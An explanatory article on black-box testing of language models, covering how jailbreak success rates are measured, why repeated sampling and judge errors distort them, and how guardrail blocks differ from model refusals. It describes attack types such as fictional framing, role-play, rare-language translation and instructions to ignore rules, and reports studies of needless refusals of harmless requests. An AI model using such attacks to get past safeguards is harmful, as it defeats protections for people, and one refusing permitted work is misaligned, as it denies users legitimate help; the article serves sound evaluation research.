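# Black-box testing of large language models and the difficulty of explaining uneven resistance to attacks

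## What is black-box testing of a language model?

Black-box testing of a language model means testing it only by sending inputs and observing outputs. The tester writes a prompt, reads the reply, changes the prompt and tries again. Most people outside the companies that build these models can test them only this way. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is often true even of outside evaluators, whose results the companies use to show that a model is safe to release.

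Much of this testing concerns refusals. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud, and testers look for inputs that get an answer anyway. An attack is an input designed to make a model do or say something it would otherwise refuse or deny. Results are usually uneven. A model may refuse a request under one attack and grant it under another, or maintain one fact when a user doubts it but abandon a different one. Anyone who can use the model can observe this pattern, but its cause is much harder to find because of how a model produces text and how it comes to refuse.

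### From a prompt to a reply

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives back a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a toy vocabulary of four words. The network computes a score for each candidate: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula then turns the scores $u$ into probabilities that add up to one:

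$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

The setting $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the four words have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token. Lower temperatures favour the most likely word, so the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 0.95 at $\tau = 0.1$.

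Because a model's replies are randomly sampled, it can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. Its resistance to a prompt is therefore the rate at which it refuses, and a single reply is only one sample.

Two sets of numbers produce these probabilities. The weights are the model's permanent settings, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Large Language Models explained briefly*, compare them to dials on a very big machine. No human sets these dials by hand. They start at random, and training adjusts them slightly, example by example. The activations are the numbers that the network computes from the weights while it processes a particular text. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a new prompt changes the activations but not the weights. An attack is therefore a text for which the same weights happen to produce a different reply, and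 it does not damage or reprogram the model.

### How a model comes to refuse

Training usually runs in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses. In preference training, the model gets pairs of replies, with one marked as better. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this last stage with a question about how to embezzle money. One reply is a refusal with a note that embezzlement is a felony, and the other is the start of a list of steps. Training makes the refusal more probable.

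A model can also learn to refuse during instruction tuning, from examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result in which refusals made up only about 5% of the tuning examples, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

The examples used to teach a model to refuse don't mark which part of a request is the reason for refusing, so the model can learn to refuse partly because of harmless wording. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had another model rewrite harmful requests from a training set to remove the harm but keep the rest of the wording. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites.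 After training on only the harmful requests and their refusals, it refused all the rewrites. When the training also included ordinary questions with answers, it still refused 71%.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also traces some false refusals to stock refusal phrases in the training data, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Training on the reasons for refusing, without the stock phrases, reduced the problem with little loss of safety. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods on three models and found that the method, as well as the data, changes how the network computes a refusal.

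Developers publish documents about what their models should refuse, but the models do not run on these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes its specification as "an interface, not an implementation" and lists several reasons why models depart from it. Training may lag behind the text or accidentally contradict it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then go wrong in a new situation. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that compliance with the document ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, both since superseded. Their 596 prompts were everyday ones and included no attacks. Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer to cultivate judgment, and they acknowledge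 that the model's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to grant a request it was trained to refuse. The team did three pretraining runs on each of 25 data recipes, then gave two copies of each resulting model the same safety training, producing 150 small models. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run had almost identical failure rates across the prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data, which differed only in the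 random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. It fell only a little further, to 0.779, when the data also differed.

So which jailbreaks work depends partly on chance in training, which no written policy could record. These models have about a billion weights. Commercial models have far more, and the effect may be larger or smaller in them.

### The model and the system around it

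Users usually interact with a system that combines the model with hidden instructions, filters and settings. The hidden instructions, or system prompt, come before the user's input. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was 1,700 words long and included a line saying that Claude does not provide information for making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Two products built on the same weights can therefore refuse different requests. OpenAI also counts memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the layers outside the model. Some systems have guardrails, which are separate filters that can block an input or an output, so a refusal may come from a filter rather than the model.

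A black-box tester sees the combined output of a system's components as a single reply. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, list this among the limits of black-box access, since testers cannot tell which components the system has or study its filters separately.

### What a tester can see

Testers with more than black-box access can ask different questions. The usual division has four kinds.

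| Access | What the tester can observe | A question it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to chosen inputs | How often does this prompt get an answer? |
| Partial, or "grey-box" | Some internal numbers, such as output probabilities or selected activations | How probable was a refusal at the first word? |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients (how much the output would shift if a given number changed slightly) | Does altering this activation change the reply? |
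| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, deployment settings, internal test results | Did the safety training cover requests like this one? |

Output probabilities are a good example of what a small step inward buys. A black-box tester who wants to know whether a model opens its reply with a refusal 1% or 3% of the time has to collect hundreds of replies. A tester who can see the probabilities can read much of the answer off directly. (Whether the full reply turns out harmful is another matter, and still takes sampling.)

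White-box access includes all the kinds of access above it in the table. Outside-the-box access is separate, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, because someone can have all the weights of an openly released model and know nothing about its training data.

Papers draw the lines between these categories differently. Casper and colleagues count permission to fine-tune a model (to train it further on one's own examples) as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify basic fine-tuning access as grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* classifies it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to describe a company that has a product's logs and system prompts but cannot see inside the model. If a test report gives only the label, readers cannot tell exactly what access the testers had.

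### Jailbreaks, pushback and misleading context

Attacks also differ in what they try to change, and a tester has to measure them differently.

A jailbreak goes after a refusal. The tester knows in advance that the model should decline, and checks whether it did.

Pushback is disagreement or pressure from a user after the model has answered, and it targets a stated belief. For example, a model answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra, the user insists that it is Sydney, and the tester examines the model's next reply. The tester needs to know the correct answer and have the model's first reply for comparison, because the model should change its answer when the user is right.

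A tester can mislead a model without arguing with it, by placing a false document or search result in its context, the text it processes before replying. The model then repeats the falsehood. Since the model may never have stated the truth in that conversation, the tester needs a second run without the document to see how the model would otherwise answer. The tester also has to consider the task, because a model asked to summarise a false article should report what the article says.

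Developers' rules treat these cases differently. In OpenAI's specification, no user can override the hard safety boundaries, but truthfulness is a default that an explicit instruction can set aside. A user who openly asks for the other side of a question and gets it has therefore not made the model break a rule. Barez and colleagues likewise list tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, separately from tests for jailbreaks. Both are called attacks, but testing is needed to find out whether a model that is weak against one is also weak against the other.

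### A grid of failure rates

All of these tests fit in a three-dimensional table of models, attacks and questions. Each cell stands for one model, one attack and one question, and holds the probability that the judge (a person, a rule or another model) counts the model's reply as a failure. Testers estimate this probability by collecting $n$ replies and dividing the number of failures by $n$.

Real grids have many holes. One part of the prompt set that Chang and colleagues used combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. That makes 27,300 possible pairs, of which the set contains 1,212, each with 20 replies per model. For each model they split the failure rate of a pair into parts, which one can write as

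$$p_{a,q} = \mu + s_a + d_q + r_{a,q}$$

where $\mu$ is the model's average, $s_a$ the general strength of template $a$, $d_q$ the effect of request $q$, and $r_{a,q}$ whatever belongs to that particular pairing. If $r$ were always zero, uneven resistance would hold little mystery: some attacks would be strong, some requests easy, and the rest would be addition. It was not zero, and it was not just noise either. After the team subtracted the template and request effects, the gap in correlation between models from one pretraining run and models that shared only their data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The pairings carried the mark of the individual run.

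A tester can use such a grid to find failures and to estimate how often they occur. One bad reply in one cell is enough to show a failure. A cell with a true failure rate of 5% will produce at least one failure in 20 independent tries about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$), so repeated tries can reveal a failure that a single try would probably miss. Estimating the failure rate requires repeated samples and a stated set of prompts to average over.

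Good estimates don't explain why one cell differs from its neighbour. In the same study, the data recipe accounted for about half of the variation in how often models failed overall, but very little of the variation in which prompts they failed on. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) make a related argument in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*. They favour explaining single cases because a strategy that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks, and different strategies may succeed through different internal mechanisms.

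### What would count as an explanation

Here is an invented grid for one system, with 100 replies in each cell. The numbers are the share of requests granted.

| | Fraud request | Weapon request |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% |
| Fictional framing | 60% | 5% |
| Claimed profession | 10% | 1% |

Fictional framing works much better on fraud than on weapons, and several explanations fit the six numbers. Safety training may have included many weapon requests written as stories but few fraud requests of any kind. It may be that the model complies with both requests equally often and a guardrail then blocks about eleven in twelve of the weapon replies, which would fit both attack rows. The fraud request may contain a harmless phrase that training linked to helpful answers. Or the judge may accept a vague sketch as a success for fraud but require working detail for weapons. More than one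 of these explanations could be true.

These explanations lead to different predictions about further tests. If the judge is responsible, rescoring the same replies with a second judge that applies a single standard should close the gap. If the phrase is responsible, a reworded fraud request with the same meaning should do much worse. A black-box tester can run both checks, but switching off the guardrail or retraining the model with more fraud examples requires the developer's help or a model the tester controls.

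An explanation should therefore predict cells that nobody has filled in yet, and intervening on the stated cause should change the result. Prediction is not enough by itself. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, one model's failures predict those of a sibling from the same pretraining run almost perfectly, but they do not explain why either model fails. A successful intervention is not enough either, since an instruction to refuse everything would set every cell to zero without explaining any of them. Matching behaviour also does not identify a cause, because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways.

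The work on harmless cues by Xue and colleagues comes fairly close to the standard, though it explains needless refusals rather than successful attacks. Their account predicts that a model will refuse harmless requests more often the closer those requests are to the cues from training, and comparisons of activations supported this prediction. They then replaced roughly 22,000 ordinary answered questions in the training data with 248 built from the cues. The refusal rate fell from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems, and from nearly 100% to 59% on a benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, where it had been 17% before any safety training. The cues matter, but either the new examples only partly broke the association or something else also caused refusals.

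## When is one attack really more successful than another?

Most attempts to explain uneven resistance start from a difference between two attack success rates. Sometimes that difference comes from how the testers counted successes. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when they judged responses with a list of refusal phrases and 2.7% when they used another language model with a scoring guide. This change moved the attack from first place among the eight to last. Researchers would need to establish that translation works against these models before trying to explain why.

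### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate looks like a property of an attack, but it also depends on the requests, the judge, the model's settings and the number of attempts. In the simplest case it is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. When testers make several attempts per request, they usually report the share of requests for which at least one attempt worked:

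$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply to request $q_i$ on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, with 1 for a success. The bracket adds one for each request with at least one success in $K$ attempts. Papers use the same name for the result whether $K$ is 1 or 400.

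The hat over ASR marks it as an estimate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain this with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Doctors use those figures to estimate survival among future patients. If one figure covered two years and the other three, the comparison would be unfair however many patients were in the trial.

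They propose two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities would be worth comparing even if the testers knew them exactly. Measurement validity means that each reported rate accurately measures the probability it stands for. To check either condition, testers must say what counts as success, which population of requests they care about, and what the attacker knows and can do.

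With 50 requests, an attack success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Testing more requests would shrink that margin, but it would not correct for a poor judge or for requests that were never harmful.

Chouldechova and colleagues found the last problem when they reread part of a set of 160 "harmful" requests that Chu and colleagues had used in 2024 to compare 17 attacks. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found that answering one would clearly break the policy it was meant to test, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether the model could do something. Without any attack, the models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests, which may be due more to the requests than to the models.

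### Repeated attempts

An attack with a 2% chance per try on a certain request has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries ($1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50}$). A tester could therefore correctly report either 2% or 64% for the same attack on the same model. The two figures measure different things, so comparing one attack's single-try rate with another's 50-try rate fails the test of conceptual coherence.

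A 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on a Llama 2 chat model from Meta. It reported a success rate of 89% for an attack that only changes the sampling settings, and 31% for one that adds an optimised string of characters to the request. Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out that the first attack drew 392 replies per request (eight at each of 49 settings) and kept the one that scored highest, while the second drew only one. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 tries will produce at least one harmful reply about 98% of the time.

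To test whether the settings themselves mattered, the team collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests at every setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries increased with temperature.

The same single-try success rate can lead to very different results over many tries. Suppose two requests out of ten always succeed and eight never do. The success rate is 20% on a single try and still 20% after 49 tries. If instead all ten requests succeed a fifth of the time, the single-try rate is also 20%, but after 49 tries nearly every request will have succeeded at least once. Higher temperatures had a milder version of this effect on the Llama model. The chance of success fell for many requests, but fewer requests had practically no chance at all. A smaller Llama 2 model did become noticeably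 easier to attack on a single try. These models are old, but the arithmetic applies to any model that samples its replies.

An attack that is allowed many attempts should therefore have to beat the plain request with equally many. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests unchanged to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had a reported rate of 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, and many of the requests were mild.

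Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on the same model, with more clearly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one reply each, none of the 50 requests succeeded. With 100 replies each, half succeeded according to the language-model judge, and all succeeded according to the list of refusal phrases. Some of those replies were incoherent or off topic.

The formula $1-(1-p)^K$ holds for a single request, but not when $p$ is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. An average of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance, which gives a 64% success rate after 50 tries. It could also mean that two requests in a hundred always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the success rate stays at 2% however many tries the attacker makes. Real sets of requests fall somewhere between these extremes.

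As a result, two attacks can change places as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes small random changes to the text was behind on the first attempt and ahead by the fifteenth. They model the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$ the success rate after $N$ attempts is then approximately

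$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a success probability close to zero. When there are many, $\alpha$ is small and extra attempts help slowly. With 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the rate at 1,000 attempts to within about two percentage points on average, against 12 for a simpler method.

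Neither attack on GPT-4.1-mini is better in general. The ranking after one try matters if a service bans users after one flagged request, and the ranking after many tries matters if an attacker can automate thousands of them.

Even when two attacks are given the same number of attempts, their success rates also depend on their settings. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of one well-known attack, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, against a small open model. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests, and the average across the nine was 39.7%. At least one of the nine succeeded on 88% of requests. Researchers who tune their own attack but run a rival's at one standard setting could therefore report a large advantage that comes mostly from the tuning.

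Budget and settings can also change together. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that rewrites requests led a fictional-framing attack by 32 points, but trailed it by 50 when both were limited to five replies per request. The rewriting attack was also cut from five parallel searches to one, so the experiment can't show how much of the reversal came from the limit on replies.

### Errors by the judge

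The translation attack did so well when replies were checked against the list of refusal phrases because any reply without those phrases counted as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping with it.

The other judges differed in more than strictness. A classifier trained on human preferences found no successes in 150 cases of the fictional-framing attack, while the language model with the scoring guide found 56. For translation, the classifier found 94 successes and the language model found 4. Without human labels for the individual replies, nobody can say how often each judge was wrong.

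With human labels, the effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate. Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful replies. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. On average it will report

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + \text{false positive rate} \times (1-\theta)$$

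Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% grades 1,000 replies, 20 of which are harmful. It would flag 18 of the harmful replies and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The reported attack success rate would be 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and 49 of the 67 apparent successes (73%) would be false.

The judge's errors matter most when failures are rare, because it then has many harmless replies to mislabel as harmful. A formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* by Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) implies that this judge overstates any true rate below one third and understates any rate above it, which makes the differences between attacks look smaller.

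The equation can be turned round to recover the true rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{reported rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

In the example, the correction gives $(0.067 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05) = 0.02$, which is the true rate. But it needs good estimates of the judge's error rates. If the false positive rate were really 6.7%, the same result from the judge would be consistent with no harmful replies at all. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false positive rate that flags 30% of replies, it takes about 200 human-labelled replies to get the interval under ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited test data. When a judge flags harmful and harmless replies almost equally often, the denominator is close to zero and, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge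 Estimation* (2026) points out, the correction becomes unstable.

A comparison can be unfair even with the same judge on both sides, if the judge makes different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each produce harmful replies half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If the judge's mistakes are mostly missed harm for the first system and mostly false alarms for the second, it can report harm rates of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. The same can happen when comparing attacks. Suppose a second attack produces garbled text that doubles the judge's false positive rate in the earlier example to 10%. The second attack's reported success rate would be 11.6% instead of 6.7%, even though it produced no more harmful replies.

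*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that errors vary this way. It compares four widely used judges with more than 6,000 human labels on replies from four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For plain requests with no attack, one judge correctly classified about 45% of the replies from a Llama model and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Even when the judges nearly all agreed, they were sometimes wrong.

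These figures make the judges look worse than they would on all replies, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals. The figures are still relevant because flagged replies are the ones counted in a success rate.

Repeated attempts also magnify the effect of judge error. If the judge with the 5% false positive rate scores 50 harmless replies to each request, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply for about 92% of requests. A model that never produces a harmful reply would therefore appear to fail on nearly all of them. Real errors probably repeat on similar replies, which would lower the figure. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compares several attacks, and the one with the most sampling, up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction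 for false positives. One remedy is to collect several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

A judge that samples its verdicts also adds noise. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack prompt as successful only if the judge returned ten "harmful" verdicts in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 points lower than with a single verdict, but they didn't fall when the judge ran at temperature zero. The temperature of the model under attack had no consistent effect. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, unlike in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. However, Monteuuis and colleagues repeated one judge's verdict rather than replacing the judge. Parts of their test used only ten prompts, so a single changed outcome could move a rate by ten points.

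### The MLCommons benchmark

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a large test whose design addresses some of these problems. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that publishes AI benchmarks, released it in October 2026. The team tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of hazard. Each system received every request in its plain form and as rewritten by attacks, always as a single message. The team implemented twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because the judge could not handle the replies to the twelfth.

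A group of language models scored whether each reply treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave usable help. Across all systems and hazards, they rated 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of replies to attacks as unsafe.

The difference is the resilience gap:

$$\mathrm{RG} = \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \mathrm{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

The non-violating rate (NVR) is the share of replies that the judge counts as safe. Here the gap is 7.57 points. A positive gap means a system gave more unsafe replies under attack.

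The gap was 19.8 points in the previous version of the benchmark, but the systems, requests, attacks and judge have all changed since then, so the drop doesn't show that models have improved.

Role-play and templates had the highest average rate of unsafe replies, at 35.7%, followed by attacks that ask for the answer inside a fixed structure, at 32.8%. Rates for encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text were between 12.0% and 14.9%, not far above the rate with no attack. This comparison is fairer than most because the team tested every attack on the same systems, using single replies and the same judge. But the team used the configuration of each attack that had worked best on a separate set of trial requests, so the rates describe attacks near their strongest. The low rate for encodings may also mean that some systems couldn't decode the request.

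The judge is the weak point because it often disagreed with human labels, missing 16.4% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagging 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't hold for the whole benchmark. At that false positive rate, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of replies even if all were safe, but it flagged only 18.65%. The 859 labelled replies were probably harder to judge than average, so their error rates can't be used to correct the results.

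This leaves the size of the gap uncertain. If attacks made the judge wrongly flag eight more in every hundred safe replies, that alone would produce a gap of about the reported size. Maple, Yucel and colleagues say the absolute rates aren't precise and judge errors may not cancel out in every comparison, but they consider the judge stable enough to grade systems relative to one another.

### Differences between hazards

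The results by hazard look at first like a map of what attacks can unlock.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain request (%) | Unsafe, under attack (%) | Resilience gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
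| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons have the largest gaps because systems almost never answered those requests when they were made without an attack. Under attack, both categories have unsafe rates slightly below the average of 18.65%.

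The same pattern holds throughout the table. The rate of unsafe replies to plain requests ranges from 1.56% to 20.31%, a spread of almost 19 points, while the rates under attack all lie within eight points of one another. The gap between the two rates therefore depends mostly on the rate for plain requests. An attack has more refusals to undo for a hazard that starts at 1.56% than for one that starts at 20.31%, where it might also accidentally prevent more unsafe replies. Maple, Yucel and colleagues make the same point, and suggest that attacks disguise the request so that systems no longer detect what they would otherwise refuse.

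The low starting rates are also based on very few replies. Each hazard has 24 plain requests, each sent to eight systems, for a total of 192 replies, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe replies.

The team selected the requests from a pool of about 12,000. It first ran the pool on twelve systems and kept the requests that drew at least two unsafe replies. Within each hazard, it then favoured those that most systems had handled safely, and two people chose the final 24. This selection suits a test of attacks, because the systems start with refusals that an attack can overturn. But the requests aren't a random sample, so the rates don't describe requests about weapons or privacy in general.

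Chouldechova and colleagues object to comparisons between hazards for a related reason. Nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests, so one hazard may be tested with much easier requests than another. They would accept the comparison if the requests for each hazard were a sample of what real users send, since the rates would then measure how often a system gives harmful answers of each kind in practice.

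### Systems that looked safer under attack

The average gap was 7.57 points, but the three smaller systems averaged about 21. Of the five larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps. Those three gave unsafe replies less often to attacks than to the same requests in plain words.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues leave several explanations open. A system may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of content. It may fail to decode or follow the rewritten request and so give a harmless reply. The judge may misread a disguised reply as safe. The systems may also be genuinely robust, or the sampling settings may have played a part. Chance could also explain a small negative gap, because each system's starting rate comes from 264 replies and has a standard error of about two points.

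Further tests could separate most of these explanations. If the system is reacting to the form of the attack, it should also refuse a harmless request in the same wrapping. If it can't follow the rewriting, it should give confused answers to harmless requests instead of refusing them. If the judge is at fault, people who decode and read the replies should find harm that it missed. MLCommons says that it may test separately for refusals triggered by the form of a jailbreak and those triggered by the harmful request itself.

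## When a request is refused, which part of the system refused it?

A refusal that seems to come from the model may come from a filter that blocked the request before the model received it. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public benchmarks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's guardrail stopped 794 of them, and the model itself refused another 790. On one benchmark of harmless requests that look dangerous, the system refused 23.6% of requests. The guardrail produced about three quarters of those refusals, so the model's training does not explain most of them.

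The same prompts triggered 146 blocks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none on Claude Haiku 4.5, so differences in refusal rates can reflect the filters rather than the models. On HarmBench, a set of clearly harmful requests, Haiku 4.5 wrote refusals to 98.4% and Opus 5 to 59.7%, but the guardrail stopped another 34.6% of the requests to Opus 5. Opus 5's own refusal rate could be anywhere from 59.7% to 94.3%, depending on how it would have responded to the blocked requests.

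### Six reasons for a missing answer

A guardrail is one of at least six things that can leave a harmful request unanswered.

| Cause | What an outsider may see | A test | Where the test fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Stock wording, an empty reply, an error code or a label | Read the labels; run the request with the filter off | Chat products rarely show labels, and only the operator can switch off the filter |
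| Hidden instructions | One product refuses, another built on the same model answers | Remove or change the instructions | Outsiders can only compare products, which may also differ in filters or model version |
| The model's training | A refusal in fresh words that fit the request | Run the weights with no filter or instructions | Closed models don't allow it |
| A switch to another model | A different style, ability or reported model name | Compare many replies with those of a reference copy | The name is the provider's word, and rare switches are hard to detect |
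| Failure to understand | A vague, mistaken or off-topic reply | Put a harmless request in the same form | The harmful request may be harder than the harmless one |
| Chance | Identical tries end differently | Repeat the request many times | The system may change between tries |

These causes can combine, and a filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model hides how the model would have responded. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate biology tasks adapted from published research. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of attempts and the model declined another 4%, or about 7% of the attempts that reached it.

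The team also asked the model to judge whether each task was acceptable, without doing it. In one GPT-5.5 configuration, the filter again blocked 40%, but the model itself refused 20%. A tester who saw only the totals would have recorded a rise from 44% to 60%, with no way to know that the model's own refusals accounted for all of it.

### Counting from the inside

Whoever runs the system can often separate blocks from the model's refusals for free. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied guardrails that stand in front of a model. When such a guardrail classifies a request as unsafe, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never receives the request. Otherwise it passes the request on unchanged. A blocked request therefore can't also produce a refusal by the model, and the two counts don't overlap. The operator knows the fixed sentence and can count blocks by exact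 match, then use a judge to count refusals among the other replies. The guardrail's share of the refusals is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{blocks}}{\text{blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

Zhang and colleagues calculated this for one text guardrail in front of two open-weight models, with 100 prompts in each cell. They varied what the guardrail could read and kept the guardrail, models, requests and judge the same.

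| What the guardrail could read | Blocks per 100 | Model refusals per 100 | Guardrail's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the request | 0 | All of the refusals | 0% |
| The text as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the attack | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The 99% setting can't occur in real use, because a deployed guardrail receives only what the attacker sends. It can occur in an evaluation, where the benchmark's files contain the plain request and the testing software may pass it to the guardrail. A results table would normally describe all three settings in the same words.

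The team thought of this analysis after collecting the data, so they could have picked out a pattern that arose by chance. They therefore registered two predictions and checked them on 20 cells they had not yet examined, and both predictions held.

A model that refuses most attacks on its own can make a useless guardrail look effective. The team tested two guardrails in front of one such model. The first could read the whole input, and the second could not read the part containing the request. The judge counted 100 of 100 replies as refusals with the first guardrail and 91 of 100 with the second, so the two setups looked about equally safe. But the first guardrail had produced 99 of the 100 refusals in its setup, and the second had produced none of the 91 in its own. The team also tested a model that tends to answer such requests. Attack success was 60% with no guardrail, 2% with the guardrail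 that could read everything, and 59% and 61% with two guardrails that could not read the request.

Zhang and colleagues caution that a guardrail's share of a system's refusals does not measure the harm it prevents. In one of their pairings of model and attack, the guardrail blocked 28 requests and had a share of 45%, but attack success was only 9 points lower than without it (48% against 57%), a difference that could be due to chance. In another, it blocked 30 requests and had a share of 41%, and attack success was 20 points lower. Many of the requests blocked in the first pairing would presumably have failed anyway. To find out what a guardrail prevents, the operator has to run the same requests with and without it.

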